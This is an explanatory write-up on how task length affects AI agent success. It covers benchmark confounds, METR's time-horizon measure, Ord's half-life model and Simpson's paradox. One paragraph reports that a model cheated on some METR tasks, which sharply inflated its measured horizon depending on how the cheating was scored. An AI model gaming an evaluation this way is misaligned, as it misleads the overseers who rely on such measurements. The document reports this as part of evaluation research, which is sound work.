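The extra reasoning also helped with problems that the original model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the original model solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. If the earlier attempts used about 16,000 tokens each, the total amount of reasoning was similar, so building on earlier work seems to have been more effective on these problems than starting afresh.

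No single stretch of reasoning in training was longer than 16,000 tokens, but the program saved summaries during training and later used them as starting points. The model therefore practised continuing from work that had already taken several stretches, so it would be misleading to say that it trained only on 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The result is good evidence that practice in short pieces can support much longer reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model can handle a long, unbroken history after training only on short ones.

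*QED-Nano* (2026) applied the same method to writing mathematical proofs. Within a single stretch, the resulting model performed about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so any advantage from the method would have to come from continuing over several stretches.

Summaries are riskier for agents than for models working on maths problems, because if an agent's summary leaves out an order it has already placed, the agent may place the order again.

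## When longer tasks are also harder or more varied

Raising the step limit leaves the task unchanged, but most benchmarks that compare short tasks with long ones use different tasks, which their developers collect and then sort by length. The long tasks usually differ from the short ones in several other ways, so a lower success rate on them may have little to do with length.

### What else changes with length

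The individual steps in longer tasks may be harder. A short office task might require an agent to copy a figure from one spreadsheet to another, and a long one to draw up a budget. The budget takes more steps, but deciding what to include is also harder than copying a number. A tester can check for this by comparing the agent's accuracy on both kinds of task in a correct-prefix test. Building the long tasks out of the same steps as the short ones avoids the problem.

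Longer tasks may also need more kinds of skill. In MAGMA-Bench, the robot benchmark by Bernat and colleagues, some missions use one robot and others use two or three. With more than one robot, the agent has to decide which robot does what and remember which are busy, as well as choose the next action. Multi-robot missions make up 3 of the 13 shortest tasks and 12 of the 28 longest. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can include each kind of task in the same proportion at every length, or compare lengths within one kind.

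The agent usually has more to read as a task goes on. Testers can control for this by cutting the history to a fixed size, but that may remove information the agent needs. When Bernat and colleagues showed the open model gpt-oss-20b only its 32 most recent messages, its success on undisturbed missions fell from 5.7% to 3.0%, and with eight messages it fell to 1.0%. A better control is to add neutral text to the short tasks until they are as long to read as the long ones, though neutral text may be easier to ignore than a real history.

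Some runs are long because the agent is failing. The agent that waited 81 turns for a colleague's reply took 98 actions, but only two of them changed anything outside its own history. Sorting tasks by the length they require, rather than the length of the agent's run, removes this problem.

A run that seems to break down near the end may have gone wrong near the beginning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault. The median first fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

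Finally, a model may have been trained less on the kinds of task that tend to be long. Bernat and colleagues left packaging missions out of training, and these made up 1 of the 13 shortest missions and 4 of the 28 longest. A four-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned completed 24% of packaging missions, compared with 38% of missions whose structure was familiar from training. An experimenter can leave untrained kinds out of the comparison, or train on equal amounts of each kind at each length. Equal amounts could mean equal numbers of tasks or equal numbers of actions, which differ because ten long tasks contain many more actions than ten short ones. Training once each way would show whether the choice matters.

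### Short and long science experiments

Nie and colleagues ran into several of these problems at once when they moved from table workflows to ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. The agent types commands to boil, melt or freeze a substance, mix chemicals or grow a plant. They sorted the tasks by the number of actions in a reference solution, which isn't necessarily the shortest. Short tasks had at most 24 actions, medium ones 25 to 40, and long ones 41 to 100.

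They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on short tasks only and, separately, on tasks of mixed lengths, three times each. All six models attempted the same thirty tasks, ten of each length, with a limit of 100 commands. The table also gives step agreement, the share of steps in a correct-prefix test on which the model chose the same command as the reference solution.

| Training | Task length | Step agreement | Completed |
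|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | Short | 87.0% | 26/30 |
| Short only | Medium | 65.4% | 15/30 |
| Short only | Long | 65.6% | 5/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Short | 81.9% | 13/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Medium | 83.0% | 9/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Long | 80.7% | 5/30 |

The models trained on short tasks completed 26 of 30 runs on short tasks and 5 of 30 on long ones. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the long tasks were also more varied. Of the ten short test tasks, four were on mixing chemicals, four on melting and two on freezing. The ten long ones were two each on mixing chemicals, melting, freezing, boiling and growing plants.

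The tasks on boiling and growing plants, which make up 12 of the 30 runs, can't account for the whole drop. If the models had failed all 12 and had done as well on the other 18 as they did on short tasks, they would have completed about 16 runs, not 5. The long versions of melting, freezing and mixing must therefore have been harder for them as well. That could be because of their length or something else about them, such as an extra piece of equipment.

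The limit of 100 commands was also tighter for long tasks. A task with a 20-action solution leaves 80 commands for mistakes, while one with a 90-action solution leaves 10. A limit proportional to the required length, like the one in the table workflows, would be fairer.

Step agreement gives some idea of what caused the decline. It fell by about 22 points between short and medium tasks, and accumulated errors can't explain that, because every test started from the reference path. The steps must have been harder or less familiar, or the longer history must have made the models less accurate. Step agreement didn't fall between medium and long tasks, but completions dropped from 15 to 5. That drop could come from having more steps at the same accuracy, from the tighter limit, or from the different mix of tasks.

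Nie and colleagues don't claim to have isolated an effect of length. They could have isolated one by using only melting tasks, with the same equipment and number of training examples at each length.

### Better steps but fewer completed tasks

Across all thirty tasks, the models trained on mixed lengths had higher step agreement than those trained on short tasks (81.61% against 69.83%) but completed fewer runs (27 of 90 against 46 of 90).

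Step agreement is an average over steps, so long tasks count for more. Judging from the percentages, the ten long tasks supplied about half of the 1,042 steps tested, and the ten short tasks about a fifth. Mixed training raised agreement by 15 to 18 points on the medium and long tasks, which contain most of the steps. It lowered agreement by five points on the short tasks, which account for 13 of the 19 lost completions.

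This doesn't explain the medium tasks, where agreement rose from 65% to 83% while completions fell from 15 to 9. How the errors are spread across tasks may matter here. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks of ten steps, and one wrong step fails a task. A model that gets every step right on five tasks and four steps right on each of the others completes five tasks with a step accuracy of 70%. A model that gets nine steps right on every task completes none, although its step accuracy is 90%.

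Agreement with the reference solution is also an imperfect measure of progress. The short-trained models completed 46 of their 90 runs, but only 3 of the 90 were on tasks where the model had matched the reference at every tested step. They must often have succeeded by another route or after a mistake. For the models trained on mixed lengths, step agreement barely predicted completion. They completed 17 of 56 runs on tasks where their agreement was at least 80% and 10 of 34 where it was lower, or about 30% in both cases. The short-trained models completed 73% of runs on their high-agreement tasks and 36% on the rest.

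In a free run, a model also has to handle situations that never arise on the reference path. The simulator failed to recognize about 10% of the commands from models trained on mixed lengths, compared with 4% from models trained on short tasks. Each unrecognized command used up part of the limit.

The training was far from equal. The short-only data contained 218 actions from 11 tasks, and the mixed data contained 1,170 actions from 39. With the reported 100 updates of eight examples each, a model could go through the short data more than three times but would see only about two-thirds of the mixed data. Nie and colleagues also used short tasks to decide which version of each short-trained model to keep, which probably helped those models on the short part of the test. The results therefore don't show that practice on longer tasks is harmful. A fair comparison would give both groups the same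 number of passes through their data and use the same tasks to choose which version of each model to keep.

### Robot missions of different lengths

MAGMA-Bench has more tasks than the ScienceWorld study, which makes it easier to estimate how much of any decline comes from the mix of tasks. Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on robot missions. The table shows the model's success rate alongside the share of missions that need more than one robot.

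| Robot skills in the expert's solution | Missions with several robots | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 3 of 13 | 72.7% |
| 16–30 | 5 of 18 | 39.3% |
| 31–45 | 10 of 24 | 32.4% |
| 46–65 | 5 of 16 | 30.0% |
| 66–90 | 12 of 28 | 21.9% |

On undisturbed missions, this model succeeded 67.6% of the time with one robot and 11.4% with several. If those rates had held at every length, the growing share of missions with several robots would have lowered overall success from about 55% on the shortest missions to 44% on the longest. The actual drop was 51 points, so the number of robots seems to explain only about a fifth of it. This is a rough estimate, because the success rates in the table also include missions with failed grasps, changed orders and interruptions.

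The mix also changed in other ways, with making coffee accounting for 4 of the 13 shortest missions but only 1 of the 28 longest. To control for this, Bernat and colleagues compared the shortest and longest undisturbed missions within each scenario and weighted every scenario equally. The average share of goals completed fell by 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points across the four models they tested. In the uncontrolled comparison, the fine-tuned model's share fell by 43 points, from 80% to 37%. The two comparisons don't cover the same missions, but they suggest that longer missions are harder even within a scenario, and that the uncontrolled figures overstate how much harder.

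OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found missions with several robots no harder, completing 74.3% of them and 73.5% of those with one robot. Its success rate also didn't fall steadily with length. A change in the mix of one-robot and several-robot missions can therefore distort the relationship between length and success for one model while barely affecting it for another. Matching tasks for difficulty works only if they are equally hard for the model being tested.

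### METR's time horizon

METR sorts tasks by how long they take people. Before its November 2026 update, its collection had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts. It normally runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time.

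METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, while a person would build it up gradually. A task that takes a person two hours could therefore take an agent anywhere from five steps to five hundred.

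METR also doesn't count repetition, the simplest way to lengthen a task, as making it longer. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. This is a reasonable definition of demanding work, but tasks that are long in this sense will usually be harder in other ways too.

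METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

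METR's caveats are strongest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

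A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

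The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage, but it also added more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If the longest tasks in a collection also need the most judgement, a lower success rate on them may reflect that need rather than their length. Reporting success by length separately for open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers would show which was responsible.

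### How well human time predicts difficulty

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. They used a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their data covered METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

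Over the whole range, tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like the same tenfold jump on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks will follow the pattern of the existing ones.

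Nguyen and Fithian also calculated, for each model, an ability score that isn't expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability in software work, even where its numbers don't quite measure task length.

Human time predicts AI success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between the two on questions about videos. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

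### A half-life for AI agents

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. If T is the agent's half-life and t is the human time for a task, then:

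P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. This is the same constant-error-rate model, but with task length measured in the minutes a human would take instead of in steps. Ord left open whether the model would fit other collections of tasks.

METR's curve instead assumes that the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, fall by a constant factor each time human time doubles. The table compares the two curves for an agent with the same 50% and 80% lengths under both.

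| Human time, as a multiple of the 50% length | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 84% |
| One half | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 7% |

The curves are practically the same for tasks shorter than the 50% length. Telling them apart requires tasks several times longer than that, which METR has lacked for the strongest models. A good fit on shorter tasks is therefore weak evidence for a constant half-life.

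Nguyen and Fithian weren't testing the half-life model, but two of their findings count against a simple version of it. One is the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Under the model, an agent with a half-life of ten minutes would complete 87% of two-minute tasks and 13% of thirty-minute ones. If these tasks are about equally hard for AI, its success rates should be much closer together.

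The other finding is that repeated runs on the same task agreed more often than expected. If an agent's chance of success depended only on human time, as METR's type of curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the half-life model gives it a 40% to 63% chance of success on each run. At those rates, six independent runs of the same task would all agree only 3% to 7% of the time, compared with the roughly two-thirds observed.

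So GPT-5's failures depended mostly on which task it had, not on bad luck during a run. A half-life could still describe average success. Each extra hour of work may add another chance that the task contains something the agent can't do at all, and average success could then fall exponentially even though repeated runs of the same task nearly always have the same result. But the decline would happen because longer tasks are more varied, so making fewer careless slips would help the agent very little.

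### Why neither measures length extrapolation

Neither measure accounts for the length of the tasks a model was trained on, which outsiders rarely know for the strongest models. A model with a 12-hour horizon may have been trained on 20-minute tasks or 20-hour tasks, and its horizon would show extrapolation only in the first case.

A rising horizon doesn't settle the question either. A new model may do better on eight-hour tasks because its developer trained it on longer tasks, because it knows more about software, or because it generalizes better from short training tasks to longer ones. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long-horizon agents, treat the trend as a measured result rather than a law, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as the same task for different generations of models.

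Measuring task length in human time is another obstacle. Since agents take fewer actions than people, a task that takes a person twice as long may need no more steps from the agent. Ord's half-life model has the same problem because it also uses human minutes. An experimenter could better isolate the effect of length by training an open model on software tasks with a known number of steps, then testing it on longer tasks from the same families.

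### A decline that appears only in the total

An agent's overall success rate can fall as tasks get longer even if, within each kind of task, it does no worse on the longer ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at each of three lengths. Some involve looking up facts and others repairing software. The repairs are much harder, and they make up a larger share of the longer tasks.

| Required length | Look-up tasks completed | Repair tasks completed | Overall |
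|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68% |
| 20 steps | 34 of 40 (85%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 49% |
| 40 steps | 9 of 10 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36% |

Within each kind of task, the agent does slightly better as tasks get longer, but its overall success rate falls by almost half. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A researcher who saw only the last column might mistake this drop for the effect of accumulating errors, because an error rate of about 4% per step would give a success rate of 68% at ten steps and 46% at twenty, close to the 49% in the table.

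Giving the two kinds of task equal weight at every length corrects the mistake, and the success rates become 50%, 55% and 60%. This works only if every kind of task occurs at every length. The ScienceWorld test had no short tasks on boiling or on growing plants, so reweighting its results could not show how much harder those tasks become when they are longer.
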